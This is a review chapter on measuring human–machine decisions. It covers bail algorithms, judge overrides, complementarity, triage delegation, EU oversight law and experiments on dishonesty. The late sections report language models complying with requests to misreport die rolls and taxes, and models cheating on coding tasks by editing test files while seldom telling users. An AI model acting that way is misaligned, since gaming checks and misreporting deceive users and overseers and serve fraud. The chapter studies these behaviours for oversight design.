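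*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in leniency between judges in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 180 offend, and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000, of whom 160 offend. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 900 and uses an algorithm to pick the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 50 of those 100 offended, detaining all 100 would leave 800 people free and 130 offences. The algorithm would match the strict judge's release rate with 30 fewer offences. Every outcome in the calculation is on record because the lenient judge released all 900.

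The lenient judge had already detained 100 people, perhaps because of something she learned at the hearing, so the algorithm never had to decide about them. Contraction therefore tests a lenient judge followed by an algorithm, rather than the algorithm alone. It also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released more people than the most lenient judge does.

The same researchers analysed bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). They trained a machine-learning model to predict what defendants would do if released. In one simulation, replacing the judges' decisions with the model's reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers also point out that judges may have aims beyond the outcome an algorithm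 predicts, so a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing one of those aims.

### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who already had an algorithm's advice. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

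An override may reflect a general preference for releasing more or fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, the researchers set the algorithm's cut-off so that it also releases 85%, then compare the shares of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. Since both release the same number of people, the loss ratio does not affect which does better.

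The missing outcomes are those of people whom the algorithm would release but the judge detained. To estimate them, the researchers examine how misconduct varies with judges' leniency among everyone below a given cut-off. Suppose one judge releases 80% of these defendants and 14% of those released offend or miss court, while another releases 90% and the figure is 15%. A straight line through the two points reaches 16% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate for an algorithm that releases them all.

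The line might make the algorithm look safer than it is if the people whom even lenient judges detain are unusually dangerous. This risk is smaller when some judges already release nearly everyone below the cut-off, because the line then extends less far beyond the data. The researchers got similar results with differently shaped lines, and also when they stopped at the most lenient judge and used upper and lower limits for the rest. They did not have to assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would. That assumption is common in such studies and would imply that all judges are equally good at spotting risk.

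Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The 2025 journal version reports the same 90% and 10%.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less successful ones, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The difference in success seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a case in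 which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Every judge in this study saw the algorithm's advice, so the study compares joint decisions with the algorithm alone. Some judges improved on the algorithm. But the study had no arm in which the same judges worked unaided, so it can't show complementarity, where the pairing beats both the algorithm alone and the judge alone.

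### Why the studies disagree

The Dane County judge did better than the score at many loss ratios, while most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the score they were compared with. Several differences between the studies could explain this contrast.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Human side of the comparison | Judge with and without the score | Judges who all saw the score |
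| Algorithm's cut-off | As the county set it | Moved to match each judge's release rate |
| Defendant who pays cash bail | Counts as burdened | Counts as released |
| Source of missing outcomes | Left as a range | Estimated from more lenient judges |
| Cases | 1,891 | 37,855 |

The cut-off probably matters most. In Dane County, the PSA recommended bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. A tool that sets bail more often than the judge will usually produce more false positives, however well it ranks people by risk. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by moving the cut-off. They compare who predicts better, while Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate what would happen if the court adopted the PSA's recommendations as they stand. The PSA could predict well and still do badly if adopted unchanged. Dane County's data could help to settle this, because the same method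 would work for a version of the PSA with a more lenient cut-off.

The judges also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender added little, so a judge had few chances to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. Dane County's judge could draw on the police account and what the defence lawyer said. If this difference in information partly explains the difference in results, the mid-Atlantic result is a reason to improve the hearings as well as to trust the algorithm.

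The two studies also define burden differently. The mid-Atlantic study counts everyone who went free as released, including the 37% of them who had been given a financial condition. The Dane County study would count similar people as having received cash bail, and as false positives if they were harmless. An algorithm that asks many harmless people for affordable sums would therefore look worse in the Dane County figures than in the mid-Atlantic ones.

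More advanced technology is a less convincing explanation. New York's model was built with machine learning and the PSA is a short list of points, but the mid-Atlantic algorithm is also a points system. Angelova and colleagues found that it predicted misconduct about as well as a model like New York's. However, the mid-Atlantic algorithm was built for the city that uses it and updated for the defendants there, whereas more than 25 states use the PSA.

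The studies also make different assumptions about missing outcomes, and the mid-Atlantic result depends heavily on them. When Angelova and colleagues used no information from the differences between judges and allowed for every possible outcome among detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Dane County's comparison of the judge with and without the score doesn't require estimating missing outcomes, because the judge was shown the score in randomly chosen cases, but it has far fewer cases. A court with many judges could combine both methods by randomly assigning judges to cases, showing them the score in a random half of their cases, and testing the algorithm at both its official cut-off and each judge's own release rate.

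## Measuring a person and a machine as one decision-maker

A court may know how often its judge is right and how often its formula is right, but not how often the judge will be right when she uses the formula. That depends on how many mistakes they share and on what she does when her judgment differs from the formula's result.

### Why the separate scores are not enough

Suppose that a judge and a formula each choose between release and bail in the same 100 cases. Each is right in 80, and both are wrong in 5. The judge is therefore wrong by herself in 15 cases, and so is the formula, which means that they disagree in 30. They agree in the other 70 and are right in 65 of those. If the decisions they agree on stand, the pair makes

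65 + 30*s*

right decisions, where *s* is the share of disagreements that end in the right decision.

| How the disagreements end | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always wrongly | 65 |
| By the toss of a coin | 80 on average |
| Correctly 70% of the time | 86 |
| Always correctly | 95 |

The pair cannot score above 95, because the judge and the formula agree on the wrong answer in 5 cases and those mistakes go uncorrected. If they were wrong in the same 20 cases, they would never disagree, and the pair would score 80 however wise the judge was. If their mistakes never overlapped, they would disagree in 40 cases, and the pair could score from 60 to 100.

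A more accurate formula can therefore produce a worse pair. Suppose the court buys one that is right in 85 cases but shares 14 of its 15 mistakes with the judge. The judge and the formula then disagree in only 7 cases. If the pair resolves 70% of those cases correctly, it makes about 84 right decisions, compared with 86 with the less accurate formula.

The calculation also assumes that the judge reads each file as carefully with the formula as without it. If she starts to skim the files because a score is attached, she will repeat more of the formula's mistakes, and her own score of 80 will no longer apply. An evaluator has to observe the pair at work to find out whether this happens.

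### Improvement over the person, and complementarity

A human-machine pair improves on the person if it scores better than the person alone. Complementarity requires the pair to beat the machine alone as well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first "human augmentation" and the second "human-AI synergy". They illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the interface, the participant pool and the machine's accuracy the same across different tasks.

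| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Working with the machine raised people's scores by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, but only the bird task showed complementarity, meaning that the pair outscored both the person and the machine alone. On the reviews, participants would have done better by adopting every one of the machine's answers. An evaluator who left out the machine's own score would miss this and conclude that the machine had helped more with the reviews.

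Complementarity becomes harder to reach as the gap in accuracy between the two parties grows. Suppose the formula is right in 90 of 100 cases, the judge is still right in 80, and both are wrong in 5. They disagree in 20 cases, and the formula is right in 15 of them. If the judge settles 70% of the disagreements correctly, the pair is right in 89 cases, 9 more than the judge alone and 1 fewer than the formula alone. She would have to settle more than 75% correctly for the pair to outperform the formula.

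The relevant comparison depends on the institution's alternatives. If the law requires a human to decide, a court considering whether to buy a formula needs to know whether its judges will decide better with it. If the formula could lawfully decide alone, the court also needs to know whether a judge using the formula decides better than the formula alone.

The answer can also depend on the measure. In the earlier bail example with 300 future offenders, the pair had a lower weighted error than either party alone only at intermediate loss ratios, and its gap in false positive rates between the two groups was larger than either party's.

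### What the person accepts and overrides

A joint score does not show why a pair succeeds or fails. To find out why, an evaluator can sort the decisions by whether the person accepted or overrode the machine's answer and whether she was right to do so. The table sorts the decisions of two invented judges who use the formula that is right in 80 cases. Both judges make 86 right decisions.

| | Deferential judge | Independent judge |
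|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 80 | 71 |
| Mistaken acceptances | 14 | 5 |
| Correct overrides | 6 | 15 |
| Mistaken overrides | 0 | 9 |
| Right decisions | 86 | 86 |

The deferential judge needs help spotting the formula's mistakes. The independent judge already catches every mistake that she does not make herself, but she also rejects nine good recommendations. Training both judges to trust the formula more would probably make the deferential judge's decisions worse.

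When there are two options, every correct override repairs one of the machine's mistakes and every mistaken override adds one. So

right decisions by the pair = right decisions by the machine + correct overrides − mistaken overrides.

The pair therefore beats the machine alone whenever more than half of the overrides are correct. The number of overrides alone is a poor guide to performance, because the independent judge overrides the formula four times as often as the deferential one and does equally well.

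Selective labels make these counts hard to obtain in court, especially for overrides that replace release with bail. The evaluator should also count overrides towards release separately from overrides towards bail, because the two kinds of mistake can cause different amounts of harm. At a loss ratio of 0.5, the independent judge's nine mistaken overrides cause 4.5 units of harm if they are all needless bail orders and 9 if they all release future offenders.

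The judge's acceptance of a recommendation does not prove that the machine influenced her, because she would have reached the same decision alone in 70 of the 100 cases. An evaluator can test whether the recommendation changed her decision or only matched it by having her record a decision before she sees the recommendation. But this changes the decision process, and as Green and Chen's experiment showed, the results may not hold for judges who see the recommendation straight away.

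### How overrides can create a disparity

Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 20 of 100 people in each of two groups for a fraud investigation. Reviewers can cancel a flag but cannot add one. They cancel 10 flags in the first group and 4 in the second, so the agency investigates 10% of the first group and 16% of the second. An audit of the software alone would find equal treatment, even though people in the second group are 1.6 times as likely to face an investigation.

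Whether the reviewers were unfair depends on which flags were mistaken. If the software wrongly flagged 10 people in the first group and 4 in the second, the reviewers may have corrected exactly the right cases. But if it wrongly flagged 10 people in each group and the reviewers cancelled only mistaken flags, they cleared everyone wrongly flagged in the first group and left six innocent people in the second under investigation. In that case, the reviewers created the disparity by being more thorough for one group, even though every cancellation was correct.

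An evaluator who checks only the overrides would miss this, so they should also check the accepted flags and report the results separately for each group. The evaluator should also find out how reviewers choose which files to open. If people in the first group are more likely to phone and complain, the agency could produce the same figures even if no reviewer is prejudiced.

### Fair predictions and unfair assisted decisions

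A disparity can also arise when the person never openly overrides the machine, because people combine a prediction with what they already believe. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, built a mathematical model in which a decision-maker wants to estimate something about a person as accurately as possible but is mistaken about how much two groups differ. Before deciding, she sees a prediction based on the average result of similar people in past data. The machine can calculate one average for both groups or a separate one for each.

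Suppose a recruiter estimates how candidates with identical CVs will score on a skills test. She believes men will average 75 and women 65, but the true averages are 71 and 69. A machine that ignores gender predicts 70 for everyone, while one that uses gender predicts 71 for men and 69 for women.

| Prediction | Used automatically (men, women) | Used by the recruiter (men, women) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender | 70 and 70 | 75 and 65 |
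| Uses gender | 71 and 69 | 72 and 68 |

The prediction of 70 matches what the recruiter already believed about the overall average and tells her nothing about the gap between men and women. She therefore keeps the whole 10-point gap. Separate predictions contradict her belief directly, and she moves towards them. If *δ* is the gap she believes in and *Δ* the true one, her estimates will on average differ by

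(1 − *w*)*δ* + *wΔ*, with *w* = *nτ*² / (2*σ*² + *nτ*²).

Here *n* is the number of past candidates, half of them from each group, and *σ* is the standard deviation of scores among similar candidates. *τ* is the standard deviation that measures her uncertainty about each group's average. With *σ* at 10, *τ* at 5 and 24 past candidates, *w* is 0.75, which gives the 4-point gap in the table. More data increases *w*, but if she is certain of her belief, *τ* is 0 and no amount of data will change her mind.

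If the institution used the predictions automatically, ignoring gender would remove the disparity but somewhat reduce accuracy. When the recruiter makes the decision, ignoring gender in the predictions makes her estimates more unequal and less accurate. Gillis and colleagues prove that this reversal holds more generally when there is enough past data and the recruiter overestimates the gap and is open to persuasion.

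The model does not show that predictions should use gender, and the law may forbid doing so. It assumes that the past data are unbiased, so it would not apply if earlier recruiters had marked women down. It also assumes that the recruiter is mistaken about women but not averse to hiring them. If she preferred to hire men, better information might not change her decisions. The model measures fairness by the gap between people who are otherwise alike, and other measures could favour a different prediction. Gillis and colleagues also cite Morgan and Pass, who used error-based measures and found that, except in trivial cases, avoiding discrimination in the machine's classification can conflict with avoiding it in the assisted decision.

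Their own experiment, which they call preliminary, only partly supports the model. They paid 1,241 online participants to guess how well people had done on a maths test. Each participant saw the test-taker's age, gender and education, plus an average score for similar test-takers. This average combined men and women for some participants and covered only the test-taker's own gender for others. Women had scored higher than men on the test. When the researchers weighted the profiles to match the real test-takers, participants who saw combined averages rated women below men, while those who saw separate averages rated them about equally.

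But the women who took the test were less likely than the men to have a degree. When the researchers compared men and women of the same age and education, participants rated them about equally with combined averages and rated women higher with separate averages. The participants misjudged how education related to women's scores, and apparently did not have the prejudice that the model assumes. Separate averages made their guesses more accurate in both comparisons, but increased the disparity between men and women of the same age and education, the comparison that matches the model's definition of fairness.

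### What two meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pools the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on chatbots. Each experiment measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples.

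Human-machine pairs did better than people alone, with an average effect size (*g*) of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair beat about 74% of unaided people. But pairs did worse than the better of the person or machine alone.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Pair compared with the better party (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
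| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |

The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. The largest contrast was between cases where the person was better alone and cases where the machine was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. A simpler explanation is that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so someone who ignored the machine would get her own score. That score is already the higher of the two when the person is better alone, but it falls short of the machine's when the machine is better.

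The average is a poor guide to any particular pair. Of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks, 140 favoured the pair over the better party. Choosing the better party after seeing the scores also slightly overstates how well it performs, because when scores are close, the higher one may be due to luck. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which a machine helps people, so 0.64 may be too high.

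The meta-analysis does not count ethical outcomes, so its results are only weak evidence about ethical performance. Of its 370 effect sizes, 315 (85%) measure accuracy in decision tasks, which is at most one part of ethical performance. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including in high-stakes decisions if she prevents rare but terrible mistakes, even if the machine is more accurate on average.

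Critics have asked whether the experiments gave people a fair chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and found that most overlooked features that help participants learn, such as telling them the outcome of each case. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better joint results, but the paper calls this finding tentative. Feedback can also backfire, as it did in Green and Chen's experiment.

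Newer evidence covers generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Pairs of a person and a machine again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the shortfall has not clearly grown.

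The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because over 90% of the comparisons did not include the machine alone and so could not test for complementarity. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced.

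Dividing the work looks more promising than having both parties make the same decision. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that gave people and machines different parts of a task had better joint results, though other features of those experiments could explain the difference. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments of this kind. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, a program classified the images it was more confident about and sent the rest to a person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for the person alone and 75% for the program alone. In another, people edited summaries that a program had drafted, and the edited summaries were worse than those people wrote by themselves.

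### Three ways to share hospital triage

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested different divisions of authority on a task with an explicit ethical standard. They asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor during a pandemic. In each round, participants had to send 16 simulated patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with only three intensive care beds and six ward beds. The researchers gave them simplified Dutch guidelines for deciding which patients had priority.

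Every participant first worked alone. They then did three more rounds, in random order:

- The program supplied information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant gave some patients to the program and decided the others. The program handed back patients whose priority was nearly equal, and alerted the participant when it could not give a patient the care it preferred because the beds were full.
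- The program decided every case, using the guidelines and the participant's earlier answers about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count.

An experienced ambulance nurse judged that 54% of all decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest when participants and the program divided the patients between them, and second highest when the program advised participants. It was lowest when participants worked alone, though not significantly lower than when the program decided everything. More patients also survived in the simulation under the first two arrangements than when the program decided everything.

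Dividing the patients therefore beat both the person alone and a program that decided everything, which looks like complementarity. But participants always worked alone first, so they may have done better later because they had practised. Each arrangement also had its own series of 16 patients. The researchers made the series similar, but if one was easier, the arrangement that used it would look better. They could have prevented this by varying which series went with which arrangement from one participant to the next.

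The reference standard was also a problem because the nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If a participant sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep the last intensive care bed for someone worse, the decision could count as a violation. Van den Bosch and colleagues think some participants planned ahead in this way, but they could not confirm it. The program followed fixed scores and did not save beds, so a better program might have reversed the ranking.

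Participants reported a lower moral burden when the program decided everything. But their sense of control did not differ significantly between arrangements, even though full delegation gave them no say during the round. An institution that asks its staff whether they feel in control could therefore fail to notice that they have lost it. Other experiments have tested whether delegation also affects how honestly people behave.

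### The assumption behind oversight law

Laws that require human oversight are based on the assumption that adding a person makes a machine's decisions safer or fairer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which can make oversight fail.

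Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this duty falls on the provider, although automation bias occurs in the deployer's organisation and depends partly on working conditions and motivation. A reviewer with 200 files to approve in a morning may be aware of automation bias and still approve them all. A breach would also be hard to prove, because showing that someone relied too much on a machine requires knowing the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias.

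In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the overseer. He proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

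Evidence that oversight often fails does not show that it must fail. Gaube and colleagues agree that overseers can miss errors, introduce biases of their own and carry responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they distinguish three levels of success: an overseer may take over when the machine reaches its limits, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. A law could reasonably require error detection without requiring the third level. There are also reasons other than accuracy to require a person, such as giving defendants someone who will listen to them.

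Whether an overseer reduces errors depends on both the overseer and the machine. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions.

| Machine's errors in 100 cases | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.75 | 6.75 |

The same reviewer improves a poor machine and makes a good one worse. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides, review reduces the number of errors only when

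*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

This reviewer improves accuracy only if the machine's error rate is above about 7.7%. The threshold for reducing harm is lower if the errors she catches are more serious than those she adds. With the machine that makes 5 errors, review still reduces total harm if a corrected error is on average more than about 1.6 times as harmful as an added one. A legal requirement for oversight can therefore make sense even when it lowers accuracy, but finding out whether it makes sense in a given case requires measuring both kinds of error.

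Deployers still have time to do this before the Act's oversight duties apply, because an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They could mix files with known errors into their reviewers' normal work and record, for each group of people affected, how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because a reviewer who finds a mistake in every fifth file will probably read more carefully than one who finds a mistake once a month.

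## Experiments on honesty, advice and delegation

Planted errors test only whether a reviewer notices a machine's mistakes. Researchers have used small experiments on lying for money and favouring a friend to study whether she would correct a mistake that benefits her, and whether working with a machine makes her more willing to do wrong.

### A die as a measure of honesty

In the simplest version, someone rolls a die in private, reports the number and gets a dollar for each point. Nobody can check the report, so she can roll a 1 and report a 6 without being caught. But a fair die lands on each number equally often, so researchers expect an honest group to report each number about equally often.

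Suppose 600 people each report one roll.

| Number on the die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reports if everyone is honest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Actual reports | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 170 |

The average report is 4.1 instead of 3.5. Luck would rarely move the average of 600 honest reports by more than about 0.14, so some people lied. Dividing the excess by the largest possible excess gives the group a score:

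dishonesty = (average report − 3.5) / (6 − 3.5).

The score is about 0 for an honest group and 1 for a group in which everyone claims a six. Here it is 0.24. There are 90 too few reports of 1, 2 and 3 and 90 too many of 5 and 6, so at least about 90 people lied. The true number could be higher, because one person may have reported a 1 as a 4 while another reported a 4 as a 6. Nobody can tell who lied. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 100 of the 170 reported sixes are genuine, so a person who reports a six is probably telling the truth.

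The same scale applies to a person, a machine, or a person who delegates the reporting to a machine, without an expert panel or loss ratio. However, a machine does not benefit from the money, so it has little incentive to lie until someone who wants the money instructs it.

### Letting a machine report the roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied such instructions in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, some participants reported die rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it in one of three ways. They could:

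- state which number the machine should report for each possible roll;
- train it on data from a player who was honest, one who cheated occasionally or one who always reported a six;
- set its goal on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with a rule for each roll | about 75% |
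| Through a machine, with chosen training data | about half |
| Through a machine, with a goal | 12–16% |

The figure for goals is the hardest to interpret, since someone who picked the middle of the scale might not have known what the machine would do. But between a third and a half of the people who cheated by setting a goal cheated as much as possible. That is at least 28% of everyone who set a goal, compared with the 5% who cheated at all when they reported for themselves. Vagueness also can't explain the result for rules, because a person who tells a machine to report a six when the die shows a one knows what will happen.

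Cheating rose even when participants had to use the machine, so the results cannot be explained by dishonest people being more willing to delegate.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of using a machine from that of delegating to anyone. People may also find it easier to lie through a human assistant or accountant. When Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions for both a language model and a human agent, they found only some evidence that people asked for more dishonesty from the machine than from the human. Much of the fall in honesty from 95% may therefore come from handing over the task and from how vague the instructions can be.

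### Requests and compliance

The written instructions also let the researchers separate what people asked for from what their agents did. Participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task and for a game in which they could gain by under-reporting their taxable income. Other people then acted as their agents and could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. GPT-4 received the same kind of instructions.

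| Task | Human agents who obeyed a fully dishonest request | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, so they differed mainly in how they responded to requests to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that, across all the models tested, machines complied with these requests 58 to 98% of the time, compared with 25 to 40% for people. The table's 42% for people is slightly above that range, but the discrepancy is small compared with the gap between people and machines.

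The researchers think machines comply more because they have no moral reluctance to lie, or at least not the kind people have. A model might also treat a request about dice as part of a harmless game. If so, it could comply less often when the request involves a real tax return.

To see where the dishonesty comes from, an evaluator needs to know both how many people ask the agent to cheat and how often it complies. Suppose that 30 of 100 people ask a human agent to cheat and 35 of 100 ask a machine. At the compliance rates for die rolls, the human agents would carry out about 13 of the requests and the machine about 33. With only 30 requests, the machine would have carried out about 28. So about 15 of the 20 extra cases come from the machine's greater compliance and the other 5 from the extra requests. An institution with these figures would prevent more cheating by making the machine refuse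 than by redesigning the screen on which people give it instructions.

Köbis and colleagues tested safeguards meant to make the system refuse to cheat. These ranged from general encouragement to behave ethically to explicit bans on cheating, and appeared either in the system's standing instructions or in the user's message. Most did not fully prevent cheating. An explicit ban on cheating in the particular task, written into the user's message, worked best. Users who want to cheat will not add such a ban themselves, so the institution would have to add it automatically and write a separate one for every task.

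### Newer models

These studies tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and current models may comply at different rates. Two papers from 2026 test related kinds of dishonesty, but not whether a model will lie because a user asks it to.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in games where a model announces what it will do and can then do something else. The paper examined 20,428 cases in which a model broke its promise. The models were pursuing their own payoffs in these games, so their behavior there may not predict whether they would falsify a tax return for a user.

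*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared what models say about cheating with what they do. It asked five models whether they would take shortcuts in 200 dilemmas each, then gave each model 120 attempts at coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. A model could cheat by editing the file that tests its program, for example, or by rewriting the program to satisfy a faulty test. Three of the models cheated 264 times in total and clearly explained the problem to the user in 72 of those cases. Stated willingness to take shortcuts was only weakly related to actual cheating, with a rank correlation of 0.30. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from few models and compares two different tasks, but it is a reason to observe how a model responds to a dishonest request instead of asking what it would do.

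### Profiting from a machine's bad decision

People can also gain from a machine's wrongdoing without asking for it. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report online experiments in which either a person made the decision and a machine acted as a check on her, or the machine decided and the person acted as the check.

People who decided first behaved much the same whether a machine or another human checked their decisions. When the machine decided first, people took advantage of its bad decisions instead of correcting them. Krügel and colleagues conclude that it is better for a person to decide and a machine to correct them than the other way round. This conclusion directly challenges arrangements in which the machine's output stands unless a person vetoes it.

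The result for the first order supports machine checks less strongly than it may seem to. If people decide similarly under a human and a machine check, the machine may be as good as the human, but both could be ineffective.

People also profit from dishonesty when their partner is human. *Ethical Free Riding* (Gross, Leib and colleagues, 2018) put people in pairs who could earn more by lying together. When participants could choose whether to change partners, some who told the truth themselves stayed with a dishonest partner and benefited from that partner's lies. An experiment to test whether machines make this worse would have to give people the same bad decisions from a human and from a machine.

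Some evidence suggests that people treat a machine partner worse than a human one. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played economic games with a human or an AI. In such games, a player can often gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less. They apparently felt freer to take advantage of a machine.

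An institution can look for the same behaviour in its own staff by comparing how often staff correct errors that help them and errors that hurt them. Suppose a benefits office pays its reviewers a bonus for keeping spending down. Its software wrongly rejects ten claims and wrongly approves ten, and a reviewer corrects two of the rejections and nine of the approvals. Catching 11 of 20 errors may look respectable, but she has left eight people without money they were owed. A reviewer who overlooked errors at random would have missed about as many of each kind.

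### Moral advice from a source people should distrust

People may also make bad decisions on a machine's advice even when they gain nothing from them. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) reports three online experiments on moral advice. The researchers recruited 2,017 US residents and analysed responses from the 1,593 who correctly answered a question about what they had read.

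Each participant imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, a recruiter thinks a stranger is better suited to a job but feels obliged to her friend. In the others, a prosecutor decides which of two suspicious firms to raid, and a health official decides who gets the next place on a kidney waiting list. An adviser then told participants either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable. The researchers chose the advice at random and told participants that nobody would learn whether they followed it.

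Participants answered on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger). In the table, anyone who answered below 50 counts as favouring the friend.

| Adviser | Participants | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 310 | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm that imitates impartial people | 323 | 20% | 34% |
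| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 309 | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 330 | 28% | 27% |
| Algorithm that imitates convicted criminals | 321 | 15% | 36% |

Advice from an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals moved participants' average answer by 17.5 points on the 100-point scale, whereas advice from a convicted criminal moved it by only 1.6. However, Krügel and colleagues tested the algorithm first and recruited a separate group for the criminal afterwards, so they did not randomly assign participants to an adviser. About 40% of the first group were men, compared with nearly two-thirds of the second. The gap remained when they adjusted for sex, age and attitudes, but other differences between the groups could have contributed to it.

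The finding that an algorithm is as influential as an impartial person is less certain. In the first experiment, the person's advice moved answers by 16 points, and the algorithm's advice had an effect about 3 points smaller. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 13 points smaller to 7 points larger, so the data are also consistent with the algorithm having a much weaker effect than the person.

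Participants also thought the advice influenced others more than themselves. Between 21% and 26% said they would have judged differently without it, while 51% to 60% thought most other participants would have. Krügel and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate how much advice affects them. The estimates about themselves could be roughly right, though, because switching the advice changed the share who favoured the friend by at most 21 percentage points. But if only about a quarter of participants were swayed, the belief that most others were is wrong. Either way, an institution can't rely much on a reviewer's claim that software sways her colleagues but not her.

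The experiments show that advice matters, but they had no group without advice, so they do not show whether people decide better with advice than alone. Advice from a suspect source can even lead to good decisions. If it is right to choose the better-qualified stranger, the algorithm that imitated criminals did the most to encourage right decisions when it advised against favouring the friend.

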